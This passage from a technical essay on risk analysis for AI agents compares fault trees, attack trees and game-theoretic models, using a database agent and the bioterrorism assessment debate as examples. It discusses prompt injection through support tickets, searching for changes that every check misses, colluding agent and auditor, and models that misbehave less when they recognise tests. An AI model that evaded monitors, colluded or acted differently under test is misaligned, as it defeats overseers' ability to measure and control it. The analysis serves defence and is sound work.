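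Srivastava and Sah put the loss at $440 million. They assign the firm an automation level of about 0.9, use 0.9 as the probability that a failure would cause harm, and estimate the maximum exposure at $500 million. Solving for the remaining term gives a 98% probability of failure per deployment:

```
$440 million = P(failure) × 0.9 × $500 million
P(failure)   ≈ 0.98
```

This calculation treats the loss from one disaster as the average loss over all deployments. A firm that had made a hundred safe deployments beforehand would get the same 98%. With the SEC's figure of $460 million, the formula gives an impossible probability of 102%.

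The estimated benefits of oversight are no more reliable. Srivastava and Sah calculate that an automation level of 0.3 would have reduced Knight Capital's expected loss to about $74 million, but this depends crucially on their assumption that a failure at that level has a 15% chance of causing harm. Under their definition, human approval alone scores 0.5, so a system whose decisions a human merely approves can't have a level of 0.3. In their credit-scoring example, they assign the same 15% chance to a level of 0.1. Their assumptions imply an elasticity of about 1.6 for Knight Capital and 0.8 for credit scoring, so even in these examples it isn't clear whether losses rise faster or slower than automation.

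They also conclude that highly automated systems should spend more on controls and less on improving the model. Their formula doesn't imply this. Cutting the probability of harm by one percentage point saves 0.01 × P(failure) × the average loss, whatever the initial probability of harm. A high probability of harm instead makes each prevented failure more valuable. The advice could still be right if a firm has few controls and the first ones are cheap and effective, but the firm would have to measure the costs to know.

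Srivastava and Sah leave empirical validation to future work. They suggest collecting more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them from systems with little automation, along with the number of deployments behind them. One possible test would compare decisions just above and just below a threshold at which regulations require human review. Until someone estimates the elasticity from such data, a team can learn more by changing the relevant events in its own tree. For the database agent, requiring an engineer to approve every deletion would add an event for that engineer's mistakes, and the company could measure that event's probability with planted test cases.

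## Why an attacker is not a random fault

The database tree excludes deliberate manipulation of the agent, so its top-event probability of 1.65 × 10⁻⁷ per action does not cover attacks. Adding a basic event for "someone attacks" with a guessed frequency would not fix this. Norman Rasmussen, who led the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, warned in 1976 that the study's assumption of random failures was "surely not valid" for deliberate human action. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) quotes that warning in its criticism of American terrorism risk assessments.

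### What the calculation assumes

A fault tree calculation takes the probabilities of the basic events as given. This is reasonable for random faults, because their frequency does not depend on the analysis. Fitting a better power supply does not make a disk fail more often, and an agent that misreads requests by accident does not deliberately choose the ones that the judges find difficult.

An attacker's actions do depend on the defences, and this undermines several steps of the calculation.

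| What an attacker does | Step that fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the weakest route | Giving each route a fixed frequency | The frequencies depend on how easy the routes are |
| Repeats failed attempts | Converting a probability per action into one per year | The attacker decides how many attempts to make |
| Seeks cases that every check misses | Using miss rates from a test set at an AND gate | The attacker's cases no longer resemble the test set |
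| Reacts to each improvement | Changing one input while holding the others constant | The improvement changes the other inputs |

The last row applies to every importance measure and to most sensitivity analyses. All of this requires only that the attacker notice what works.

### Two routes to the same database

Suppose an attacker can try to delete a company's records either through text hidden in a support ticket, which succeeds with probability 0.30, or with a stolen access token, which succeeds with probability 0.20. The company improves its handling of tickets and cuts the ticket route to 0.03. An analyst who assumes that attackers use each route half the time gets a very different result from one who assumes that they take the better route:

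```
Fixed even odds
  Before: 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.25
  After:  0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.115   (down 54%)

Attacker takes the better route
  Before: the larger of 0.30 and 0.20 = 0.30
  After:  the larger of 0.03 and 0.20 = 0.20   (down 33%)
```

Cutting the ticket route to 0.20 would have worked just as well as cutting it to 0.03 against the attacker who chooses between routes. Further work on the ticket route was wasted unless the company also improved the token route.

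The two assumptions can also lead to different defences. Suppose the same budget could bring both routes down to 0.15. An analyst who assumes fixed odds would reject that plan, because 0.15 is worse than 0.115. But an attacker who chooses the route would succeed 15% of the time under that plan and 20% of the time under the other. Gregory Parnell, who chaired a National Research Council committee on bioterrorism risk, says in Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* that treating an adversary's decisions as uncertain hazards can change the ranking of risks and may underestimate them. In this example it cannot overestimate them, because an average of two probabilities is never higher than the larger one.

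### Trying again, or waiting

An attacker who makes ten independent attempts through the token route, each with a 0.20 chance of success, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.80¹⁰ = 0.89. Before the company fixed the ticket route, where each attempt had a 0.30 chance, at least one of ten attempts would have succeeded with probability 0.97. Reducing the chance of success per attempt by a third therefore reduces a persistent attacker's chance by only 8%. Stopping the attacker after three attempts would lower the probability further, to 0.49, if the attacker can't return under another name.

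Real attempts are rarely independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than these figures suggest.

An attacker can raise the success rate by waiting. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes an attacker who strikes only on days when the chance of success is above some threshold. If the daily chance is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, an attacker with a threshold of 0.5 waits two days on average and succeeds 75% of the time. An attacker with a threshold of 0.9 waits ten days on average and succeeds 95% of the time. Both face the same defences, so an analyst cannot give a single probability that an attack succeeds without specifying how patient the attacker is.

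For the database agent, an attacker's patience matters most for the bypass, C. If a debugging setting leaves the checks off 0.2% of the time, an accident has a 0.2% chance of happening while they are off. An attacker who can tell when the checks are off will act only then, so the probability that they are off during an attack is 1.

### Searching for a change that every check misses

In the baseline tree, a harmful change that reaches the checks has a 0.0013 chance of getting past all three. If the judges' misses overlap as much as Yang measured, the chance is about 0.0065. An attacker who can practise on a copy of the checks can keep trying until a change passes. If the attacker draws harmful changes at random, this would take about 770 tries on average in the baseline case and about 150 with the overlap. An attacker who learns from the failures would need fewer.

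The attacker can then submit that one change to the live system. If the checks give the same verdicts as before, the change passes, and the company's log shows no earlier blocked attempts. The probability of the top event for that action is then B, the 0.05 chance that people fail to reverse the change in time, about 300,000 times the baseline. B would probably be higher than 0.05, since the attacker can choose a change that is hard to notice and submit it on a holiday weekend.

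Reducing the number of misses that checks share by chance makes an attacker's search for one longer but does not prevent it. Even checks whose misses are independent will share some, and the attacker needs only one.

### The dispute over bioterrorism

Risk analysts argued about these problems in the years after the September 2001 attacks. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a risk assessment of 28 biological agents that terrorists might release. The assessment used an 18-stage event tree, and experts supplied probabilities for the terrorists' decisions as well as for chance events.

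A committee of the National Research Council reviewed the assessment in 2008 and advised against using it for decisions until DHS had corrected it. The committee wrote that, for problems this complex, the probability that an adversary chooses a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". It also objected to how the tree handled repeated attacks, because every assumption and parameter would change after one attack and the analyst could not simply run the same tree again. In an appendix, *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, Brown, Carlyle and Wood wrote that static probabilities "make no sense" when the attacker can observe the defender's decisions and react.

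The committee considered probability adequate for describing uncertainty. The National Academies' chapter on remedies, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, recommends using models of intelligent adversaries in addition to event trees, which the committee still considered useful for directing attention to the most uncertain events.

In its response to a draft, DHS (2008) argued that the intelligence analysts had already accounted for the terrorists' aims in their probabilities. It also objected that a model in which terrorists always do the greatest possible damage amounts to worst-case planning. A biological attack has many unintuitive steps, and even with elaborate simulations, the US government cannot always predict the consequences. The model would need data on the consequences that terrorists expect, and nobody has those data. DHS did agree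 to explore other models.

The objection about worst cases is partly valid. In the two-route example, if the attacker identifies the better route only 80% of the time, the company's improvement reduces the attacker's success rate from 0.28 to 0.166, or by 41%. If the attacker hasn't heard about the improvement and keeps using tickets, the rate falls from 0.30 to 0.03, or by 90%. The fully informed attacker and the attacker with fixed even odds are therefore two of several possible assumptions, and DHS's objection gives no reason to prefer the second.

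### The case for estimating attack probabilities

*Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) is the fullest defence of the DHS approach. Bennett had managed the assessment, and Brown had served on the committee that criticised it. The paper argues that experts who give numbers at least make clear what they mean. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When one of its writers later asked the others what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

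To account for adaptive attackers, Ezell and colleagues propose taking the present defences and the terrorists' known aims as a baseline, estimating probabilities conditional on it, and reassessing them whenever the defences change. They see no fundamental difference between this and conditioning a probability for a natural or engineered system. They concede that attack probabilities are the hardest part of the calculation and that it is nearly impossible to know whether terrorists have noticed a new defence. They therefore suggest showing decision makers the baseline alongside the reassessed risk, and they accept that no single model is sufficient.

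Reassessment gives the right answer in the two-route example. Once the company has fixed the ticket route, the expert raises the probability that the attacker will use the token from 0.5 to 1, and the tree gives 0.20. But to make that change, the expert has to work out which route the attacker would now prefer, so the probability has become an output of analysis. The remaining dispute is whether to do this reasoning in an expert's head or in a model that other people can check and rerun for each proposed defence. A model is much more practical for a company comparing twenty possible improvements.

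Multiplying separate estimates causes further problems. *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) examines a formula that multiplies the probability of an attack (threat), the probability that it succeeds (vulnerability) and the resulting loss (consequence). Cox objects that the formula ignores correlations between these terms, that the terms are ambiguous and subjective, that the resulting risks are not additive, and that the scores cannot be used to find the best way to divide a defence budget.

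Multiplying average threat by average vulnerability can understate the probability of a successful attack when the two are correlated. Suppose guards are absent half the time, and an attack succeeds with probability 0.8 when they are absent and 0.2 when they are present. An attacker strikes with probability 0.1 when the guards are absent and never when they are present. The average threat is 0.05 and the average vulnerability is 0.5, so multiplying them gives 0.025. The true probability of a successful attack is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04.

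In its 2010 review, the National Research Council found the product formula inadequate for calculating terrorism risk, though suitable in a looser form for organising information. It also judged DHS's models of earthquakes, floods and hurricanes, which use the same product, to be near the state of the art. Unlike a flood, an attacker can look for the weakest point in the defences before deciding when to strike.

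### How an estimate can raise the risk

Brown and Cox go further and argue that acting on such estimates can make matters worse. In one of their examples, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two, which the defender has probably prepared for, and the bottom two, which probably won't work, and chooses the third. The attacks ranked most likely now have a probability of zero. A less confident attacker might instead copy whichever attack the experts consider most likely to succeed, so that any ranking, even a random one, would come true.

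The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, a recent review of terrorism risk methods, replies that Brown and Cox's argument assumes attackers know the defender's probabilities, and that it leads to calculating no probabilities at all. The review recommends Bayesian methods. The first objection answers Brown and Cox's ranking example, but not their two other examples, in which the defender's estimates remain secret.

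An attacker might target one of two ports. An attack succeeds with probability 0.3 at the harder port and 0.6 at the easier one, and a successful attack on an unprotected port kills a million people. The defender can protect one port heavily, reducing deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, reducing deaths at either to 200,000. The best choice depends on whether the attacker can find out in advance if an attack on the easier port will fail, and switch to the harder port if so.

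| Defence | Expected deaths, no research by the attacker | Expected deaths, attacker researches the easier port |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the easier port heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Protect both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 |

An analyst who considers only what the defender knows would predict an attack on the easier port and concentrate the defences there. If the attacker does the research, that plan saves 540,000 lives, while protecting both ports saves 576,000. Brown and Cox concede that the conventional answer is correct when research can't change the attacker's choice, for example if it could only move the 0.6 to 0.4 or 0.8 and the 0.3 to 0.25 or 0.35.

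They also claim that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both ports, because the attacker then sometimes gives up. Their numbers don't support this if risk means the probability of a successful attack. Research lowers the probability of an attack from 1 to 0.72, but every attack that goes ahead then succeeds, so the probability of a successful attack rises from 0.60 to 0.72. Fewer attempts are therefore weak evidence that a system has become safer.

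Their other example uses invented records of past attacks.

| Attackers | Type 1 attacks that succeeded | Type 2 attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Type 2 is easier for both groups of attackers, but it looks harder in the combined figures because the ordinary attackers mostly chose it. A defender who sees only the top row would therefore strengthen the defences against type 1. If that pushed all the type 1 attackers into type 2, the overall success rate would rise from 29% to 49%. A company's log of attacks on its agent could be misleading in the same way if it combined skilled and unskilled attackers.

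Ezell and Andrew Collins objected in a letter that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that the alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot consider knowledge they don't have, and that one small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. Their logic is correct, and the counterexample shows that the conventional method can choose the wrong defence, but neither side offers data on how often it does so in practice.

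### Probabilities conditional on an attack

An analyst can avoid the dispute by leaving out the frequency of attacks and estimating only the probability that an attack succeeds if it happens, provided the attack is specified narrowly enough. In the two-route example, the success rates of 0.30 and 0.20 were correct under both assumptions about the attacker, but the average over the two routes, 0.25, was not.

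Specifying the attacker's route may not be enough to determine the probability of success. An attack on the easier port has a 0.6 chance of success before the attacker does any research, but if the attacker goes ahead only after learning that it will work, the chance of success given an attack is 1. In the records of past attacks, the success rate for each type of attack also depended on who was attacking. A usable condition therefore has to cover the attacker's skill, knowledge, timing and number of attempts as well as the route. A company could hire people to test the claim that "an outsider with no copy of the checks, limited to ten support tickets, succeeds with probability 0.2", but it could not test "an attack succeeds with probability 0.2" because that claim leaves these conditions out.

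Such a number also applies only to the defences that the testers faced. The National Research Council accepts that analysts could in principle use conditional probabilities to capture the dependence between threat, vulnerability and consequence, and could still multiply them. It objects that these probabilities do not represent feedback, in which a change to one factor alters the others. After each improvement to the defences, the testers have to look for the best remaining attack instead of repeating the old one.

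Some events keep their ordinary probabilities during an attack. Backup disks, for example, fail at their usual rate if the attacker can't influence them. Automated attacks that try the same thing on every system also behave more like random faults, because they don't react to a particular company's defences.

### Hostile input to an agent

An outsider may be able to influence an agent through anything it reads, such as a customer's message or a web page. In the experiments by Rubey and colleagues, such attacks often succeeded even without a hardware fault.

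For the database agent, A has an accidental part and a deliberate part. The company can estimate the frequency of the accidental part from its records, but the deliberate part depends on who can plant text, what they want and which changes they expect to get past the checks. A year without attacks is weak evidence about next year if a new feature lets customers upload files that the agent reads. The company should therefore report the accidental risk per action or per year, and report the result for a specified attacker separately. A combined number would look like a measured frequency even though it depends on an assumption about the attacker.

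### Systems that behave differently under test

An agent's behaviour can also depend on whether it is being tested, even without an outside attacker. Evaluators have found that some language models can recognise tests and misbehave less often when they do. This difference does not require a plan to deceive, because training on situations that resemble tests could also produce it. It violates the assumption that faults occur equally often whether or not anyone is measuring them.

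Suppose an agent proposes a harmful change in 1% of the situations it treats as real and in none of those it treats as tests. If it recognises 90% of the trials as tests, the measured rate is 0.1%. If it treats all its live work as real, the live rate is 1%, and the probability of the top event is ten times what the measured rate implies.

A larger test does not correct this. By the rule of three, 3,000 trials without a failure support a claim that A is at most 0.001. If the agent recognised 2,700 of them as tests, only the other 300 are informative about its live behaviour, and they support a weaker limit of 0.01. If it recognised all of them, the trials set no limit on the live rate. The confidence interval does not reflect this problem because it covers only sampling error, and the analyst usually doesn't know how many trials the agent recognised.

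Records of live work are better evidence, as long as engineers draw the review sample afterwards and the agent has no information beforehand about which actions it will include. To estimate A, the sample must also include proposals that the checks blocked.

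## Methods for modelling an attacker

An analyst who can't assign a probability to an attacker's choices can still calculate the consequences of those choices. The method that takes the least work reuses the existing fault tree and needs no new data.

### Setting attackable events to 1

The analyst marks every basic event that an attacker could cause, sets its probability to 1 and recomputes the top event. Suppose an attacker can put text in front of the database agent and practise on copies of its checks. This attacker could cause A (the harmful proposal) and R, J1 and J2 (the misses by the three checks), but can't change the company's settings, so C keeps its ordinary value:

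```
Top = A × B × P(C or (R and J1 and J2))
    = 1 × 0.05 × 1
    = 0.05 per attempt
```

Setting an event to 1 removes it from the cut sets. Setting A, R, J1 and J2 to 1 therefore shrinks {A, B, R, J1, J2} to {B}, which leaves recovery as the only protection. If each recovery fails independently with probability 0.05, an attacker who makes ten attempts causes the top event at least once with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

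The events to mark depend on the attacker. The figures below use the joint miss rate of 0.05 for the two judges.

| Attacker | Events set to 1 | Top event per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Can plant text but knows nothing about the checks | A | 0.0004 |
| Also has a copy of the rule check | A, R | 0.0026 |
| Also has copies of both judges | A, R, J1, J2 | 0.05 |
| Can also stop the engineers from restoring the data | A, B, R, J1, J2 | 1 |

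The checks cut the first attacker's chance of success by a factor of more than 100, but only because that attacker doesn't know what the checks miss. Recovery protects equally against the first three attackers.

The calculation also changes which improvements look worthwhile. Halving the rule check's miss rate reduces the accidental risk by 38% but leaves the 0.05 unchanged, whereas halving B halves both. Another option is to give the agent a database account that can't delete or overwrite customer records. If the company gets those permissions wrong 1% of the time and the attacker can't alter them, the 0.05 falls to 0.0005.

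This method is weak because it assumes that an attacker can cause every marked event with certainty and without effort. An event that an attacker could cause in an afternoon counts the same as one that would take a year. An analyst who marks too many events will also get an answer of 1 for almost any system.

### Attack trees

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts the attacker's goal at the root of a tree and the steps towards it below, joined by the same AND and OR gates as in a fault tree. An attack tree also records the difficulty of each step, since each leaf can have a cost, a required skill or a probability of success.

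Schneier's example is a safe, which an attacker could open by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting it open or arranging for someone to install it badly. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owner paid that person more, so that the bribe rose to $80,000, the cheapest such attack would cost $60,000, presumably to hire thugs to make threats. The tree shows how the attacker would react without requiring an estimate of how often people attack safes.

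A small tree for the database agent has two routes:

```
A destructive change runs on the live database
└─ OR
   ├─ Through the agent
   │  └─ AND
   │     ├─ Plant instructions in a support ticket
   │     └─ Craft a change that every check misses
   └─ With a stolen token
      └─ AND
         ├─ Trick an engineer into revealing a token
         └─ Use the token before it expires
```

At an AND gate, costs add, the hardest step sets the required skill, and probabilities multiply if the steps are independent. At an OR gate, the attacker takes the best available value. The leaf values here are illustrative.

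| Step or route | Cost | Skill (1 to 5) | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant instructions in a ticket | $100 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Craft a change that every check misses | $2,000 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Through the agent (AND) | $2,100 | 4 | 0.30 |
| Trick an engineer | $500 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Use the token in time | $100 | 2 | 0.80 |
| With a stolen token (AND) | $600 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Best value for the attacker (OR) | $600 | 2 | 0.30 |

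The $600 cost and the 30% chance of success in the bottom row come from different attacks. An attacker can spend $600 for a 20% chance or $2,100 for a 30% chance. The analyst therefore has to know whether the likely attacker is short of money, short of skill or determined to succeed.

Mauw and Oostdijk (2005), in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, worked out when this gate-by-gate calculation is valid. They define an attack as a collection of steps, and the meaning of a tree as the set of attacks it allows. One branch of their example tree, whose goal is a free lunch, allows two attacks: ordering a meal and leaving through the bathroom window, or ordering a meal and running. Two trees with different shapes are equivalent if they allow the same attacks, so a sound calculation should give the same answer for both.

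Calculating up the tree gives the same answer for equivalent trees if the AND rule distributes over the OR rule. The cost of an attack meets this condition, because x + min(y, z) = min(x + y, x + z). The cost of defending against every attack does not. Its AND rule takes the minimum, because blocking the cheapest step stops an attack, and its OR rule adds, because the defender must stop every alternative. Suppose an attack needs step x and either y or z, and blocking x, y and z costs 5, 3 and 4 respectively. Calculating up this tree gives min(5, 3 + 4) = 5, which is correct because blocking x stops both attacks. An equivalent tree that lists the two attacks separately gives min(5, 3) + min(5, 4) = 7.

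### The same tree, a different OR gate

Attack trees and fault trees have the same structure and the same minimal sets, but their probabilities are calculated differently. *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees* (Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga, 2021) points out that many reviews overlook this difference. At an OR gate, a fault tree gives the probability that at least one input occurs. An attack tree usually gives the highest probability among the inputs, because an attacker may try only the most promising route. For one small tree with the same leaf values, the result is 0.455 as a fault tree and 0.35 as an attack tree.

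In the database example, the fault tree rule would give 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.44, which is right for an attacker who can spend $2,700 and tries both routes independently. The maximum, 0.30, is right for an attacker who gets only one try. The analyst should therefore choose the rule that fits the attacker, regardless of what the tree is called in the software.

Attacks also differ from component failures in how times combine. Two components wear out in parallel, so both have failed once the later one fails. A lone burglar who has to disable an alarm and then silence a dog needs the sum of the two times.

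*The marriage between safety and cybersecurity* (Stoelinga, Kolb and colleagues) warns against "mindlessly" combining the two calculations. (Its summary table gives the minimum for an attack tree's OR gate, apparently a misprint for the maximum.) The paper also describes measures that help safety but harm security, or the reverse. A locked door keeps out burglars but traps the owner in a fire. Similarly, letting only one senior engineer restore backups makes them harder for an attacker to tamper with, but raises B whenever that engineer is asleep.

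### Attack-fault trees

Some leaves of an attack tree describe conditions rather than actions by the attacker. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) includes a tree for stealing a PIN in which one route requires the attacker to intercept transactions and also requires weak encryption. The attacker can spend resources on the interception, but the weak encryption is a property of the system. An attack-fault tree separates the two kinds of event.

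*Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees* (Kumar and Stoelinga, 2017) uses such trees to find the most likely attack path or the most costly failure within a given time or budget. Analysts can also use the trees to find the attack step that most influences a result, which is a form of sensitivity analysis that allows for the attacker's choices.

A simpler version gives each random event a probability and each chosen event a cost. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) illustrates this with a system of two components. Disabling either one shuts the system down. A component is disabled only if it fails by chance (probability 0.5) and the attacker pays 10 to attack it.

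| What the attacker knows | Maximum spending | Probability of shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the failures | 10 | 0.50 |
| Nothing about the failures | 20 | 0.75 |
| Which components have failed | 10 | 0.75 |

Knowing which components have failed halves the most an attacker must spend for a 75% chance. Average spending is even lower, at 7.5, because the attacker spends nothing in the quarter of cases where neither component has failed.

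The method outputs a Pareto front, the list of attacks for which no alternative both takes fewer resources and is more likely to succeed. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg computes one for an oil pipeline, measuring resources in days of attack time. With no attack, the probability of a spill over a year is 0.0021. It rises to 0.004 with 346 days of attack time, 0.054 with 541 days and 1 with 546 days. Only these four of about two billion possible strategies are on the front. Five extra days raise the probability of a spill from about 5% to certainty, so a defence that only delays the attack by a week would do little. Setting the probabilities of the attackable events to 1 would have given the final spill probability but not the 546 days needed to reach it.

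For the database agent, the front might look like this, if planting text costs $100, finding a change that passes every check costs $2,000, and both steps always succeed:

| Attacker's spending | Probability of the top event |
|---|---|
| $0 | 0.0000004 per action, from accidents |
| $100 | 0.0004 per attempt |
| $2,100 | 0.05 per attempt |

An attacker who can see when a configuration error has switched off the checks could wait for that error, which has a probability of 0.05, and attack for $100. Hiding the state of the checks from outsiders can therefore add up to $2,000 to the attacker's cost per successful search, though it does not affect accidents.

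Budde and colleagues found in 2021 that no method combining attack trees and fault trees included defences. Attack-fault-defense trees have since added defences, and *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) applies these trees to satellites. Stoelinga and colleagues surveyed ten methods for analysing safety and security together and found no large case studies. A pipeline was among the few medium-sized ones.

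### Defender-attacker-defender models

A company deciding which defences to buy can compare them with a defender-attacker-defender model, which has three moves. The defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and chooses an attack, and the defender then limits the damage. The analyst solves the model backwards, starting with the response that best limits the damage from each attack.

Suppose the company can afford one of three defences. A successful deletion costs $200,000 if the engineers have to restore last night's backup and re-enter the day's orders, but only $40,000 if they have hourly snapshots in a separate account. The success rates come from the earlier two-route example: 0.30 for tickets and 0.20 for a token at present, 0.03 and 0.20 with a ticket filter, and 0.15 for each after hardening both. Multiplying the success rates by the losses gives the expected loss per attack:

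| Defence | Attack through tickets | Attack with a token | Attacker's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter tickets | $6,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Harden both routes | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Keep hourly snapshots | $12,000 | $8,000 | $12,000 |

The company should buy the snapshots. Assuming fixed even odds would not change that choice, but it would again rank the filter above hardening both routes.

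These results require information about the attacker that a fault tree doesn't use:

- Aims. Snapshots don't help against someone who wants to steal the records. If a theft also costs $200,000, the snapshots become the worst choice, with an expected loss of $60,000, and hardening both routes becomes the best.
- Knowledge. An attacker who hasn't noticed the filter may keep using tickets. The expected loss with the filter is then $6,000, lower than with either alternative.
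- Budget. An attacker with only $600 can't afford the ticket route, so the loss with snapshots falls to $8,000.

If the defender can keep a choice secret, the best plan may be to vary it at random. Suppose one reviewer can inspect either tickets or token use each day. If the reviewer inspects tickets, the expected loss is $6,000 from an attack through tickets and $40,000 from an attack with a token. If the reviewer inspects token use, the expected losses are $60,000 and $4,000 respectively. An attacker who knows the schedule can therefore cause an expected loss of at least $40,000. If the reviewer secretly inspects tickets on a random 62% of days, the expected loss is about $26,400 by either route. The National Research Council applies the minimax theorem, which underlies this calculation, to a payoff table of smallpox attacks and defences, starting with stockpiling vaccine as the most basic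 defence.

*Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2009) models bioterrorism in three moves, in which the defender prepares, the attacker chooses an attack, and the defender tries to reduce its consequences. The data are notional, so the model demonstrates the method rather than recommending a particular purchase. Brown, Carlyle and Wood contributed a model to the National Research Council review that allocates a limited defence budget to minimise an upper bound on the expected damage. They cite more than a hundred vulnerability analyses of infrastructure as validation of such methods, which partly answers the objection that only toy examples support them. However, infrastructure is probably easier to model than bioterrorism, because engineers can calculate what happens when a power line goes down.

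Standard game theory also assumes that each side knows what the other wants. Adversarial risk analysis drops that assumption. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes the method as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis.

### Between fixed odds and the worst case

Paté-Cornell and Guikema (2002), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Terrorist Threats*, propose a compromise for defenders who are unsure what the attacker wants. They make the probability of each attack proportional to its expected value to the attacker:

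```
P(attack i) = value of attack i to the attacker / total value of all possible attacks
```

The value of an attack to the attacker depends on how likely the attacker thinks it is to succeed and on what the attacker wants. If the database attacker values an attack by the company's expected loss, 40/46 (87%) of attacks take the token route when the filter is in place. The expected loss is then $35,600 with the filter, $30,000 with both routes hardened and $10,400 with snapshots. The defences rank in the same order as against the fully informed attacker, but the expected loss with both routes hardened is now only $5,600 lower than with the filter, instead of $10,000 lower. Unlike an expert's fixed estimate, these attack probabilities change automatically when the company changes its defences.

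A weakness of the formula is that adding the same amount to the value of every attack changes the probabilities, even though it doesn't change which attack the attacker prefers. If each attack also brought the attacker publicity worth $100,000, the share of attacks using a token would fall from 87% to 57%. Paté-Cornell and Guikema use fictitious numbers. An analyst who adopts the formula should test several ways of scoring the attacker's aims.

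### An audit model with an average and a worst case

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) reports both an average and a worst case for audits of AI agents. Its example is an agent that checks a company's purchase orders, invoices and goods receipts. The model includes four faults: hidden instructions in a supplier's note, a duplicate invoice with altered payee details, an operator who rewrites the log, and secret coordination between the agent and an auditing agent.

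They grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects: who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. For each fault that the agent missed, the model then multiplies three terms:

```
P(audit reveals the fault) = P(auditor catches it, given that the agent missed it)
                             × P(auditor's organisation reports it)
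                             × 1 if the records could reveal it, or 0 if not
```

The first term uses the beta factor, the share of misses with a common cause. Ghanem and Al-Bander set it at 0.90, 0.70, 0.46 and 0.05 for the four grades of shared technology, and assume that agent and auditor each miss 10% of faults. They set the probability that an auditor reports a fault it has caught at 0.6 for an internal team, 0.9 for an external firm and 1.0 for an auditor that a regulator appoints. An internal team whose auditing agent uses the same model family catches 9.9% of the faults that the agent missed and reports 60% of those, so it reports 5.9% of the missed faults. It can't detect the rewritten log or the coordination, because its records aren't tamper-evident.

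| Audit | Average over the four faults | Worst fault |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 3.0% | 0% |
| External firm, same model family, tamper-evident logs | 29.2% | 8.9% |
| Regulator's auditor, different technology, provider's logs | 46.5% | 0% |
| Internal team, different technology, attested records | 55.8% | 51.6% |
| External firm, different technology, attested records | 83.7% | 77.3% |

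(Attested records come from a protected environment that lets outsiders verify which code produced them.)

The two columns can rank the audits differently. The regulator's auditor has a better average than the external firm that uses the agent's own model family, but an attacker could defeat the regulator's auditor every time by rewriting the log. In the worst case, the first and third audits both score zero, although the regulator's auditor catches at least 86% of two kinds of fault and the internal team catches 6%.

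Ghanem and Al-Bander chose these inputs rather than measuring them on real audits. With plausible alternatives, the internal team's 5.9% could be anywhere from 2.0% to 15.7%, and a stricter reading of the deterministic checks reduces the best audit's worst case from 77.3% to 45.8%. The zeros depend on the list of faults but not on those inputs. Adding a fifth fault, in which the provider fabricates records before anyone can secure them, reduces the worst case to zero for every audit without attested records.

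Even the 77.3% figure may be too optimistic against an adaptive attacker. It assumes that the attacker chooses the kind of fault, but it uses an average miss rate within each kind. An attacker who could practise on copies of the agent and the auditor would look for hidden instructions that both miss.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Data needed | Question answered | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|
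| Setting events to 1 | The fault tree and a list of attackable events | What still protects the system? | Treats difficult attacks as free |
| Attack tree | Cost, skill or success rate of each step | What is the attacker's best route? | Misses routes that nobody listed |
| Attack-fault tree | The same, plus failure probabilities and what the attacker can observe | What can an attacker achieve with a given budget? | Gives precise results from guessed costs |
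| Defender-attacker-defender model | The attacker's aims, knowledge and budget, and the loss for each combination | Which defence should the company buy? | Finds the best defence against the wrong attacker |
| Audit model | Independence grades, shared-miss rates and reporting rates | Which audit would catch a chosen fault? | Depends on assumed inputs and the list of faults |

The choice of method can change the results. *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (Merrick and Parnell, 2011) applies event trees, decision trees, game theory and other methods to the same problem (screening shipping containers for radiological material) and describes significant differences in assumptions and results.

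Worst-case results can also be too pessimistic to guide spending, as DHS argued about bioterrorism. With the attackable events set to 1, the database agent has a 0.05 chance of disaster per attempt whether it has three checks or none. A company that looked only at that number could stop paying for the checks. But suppose only 1 attacker in 100 has copies of the checks, and the rest plant text without knowing whether it will get past them. The average chance of success is then 0.0009 with the checks and 0.05 without them, so the checks prevent about 98% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, as well as most accidents.

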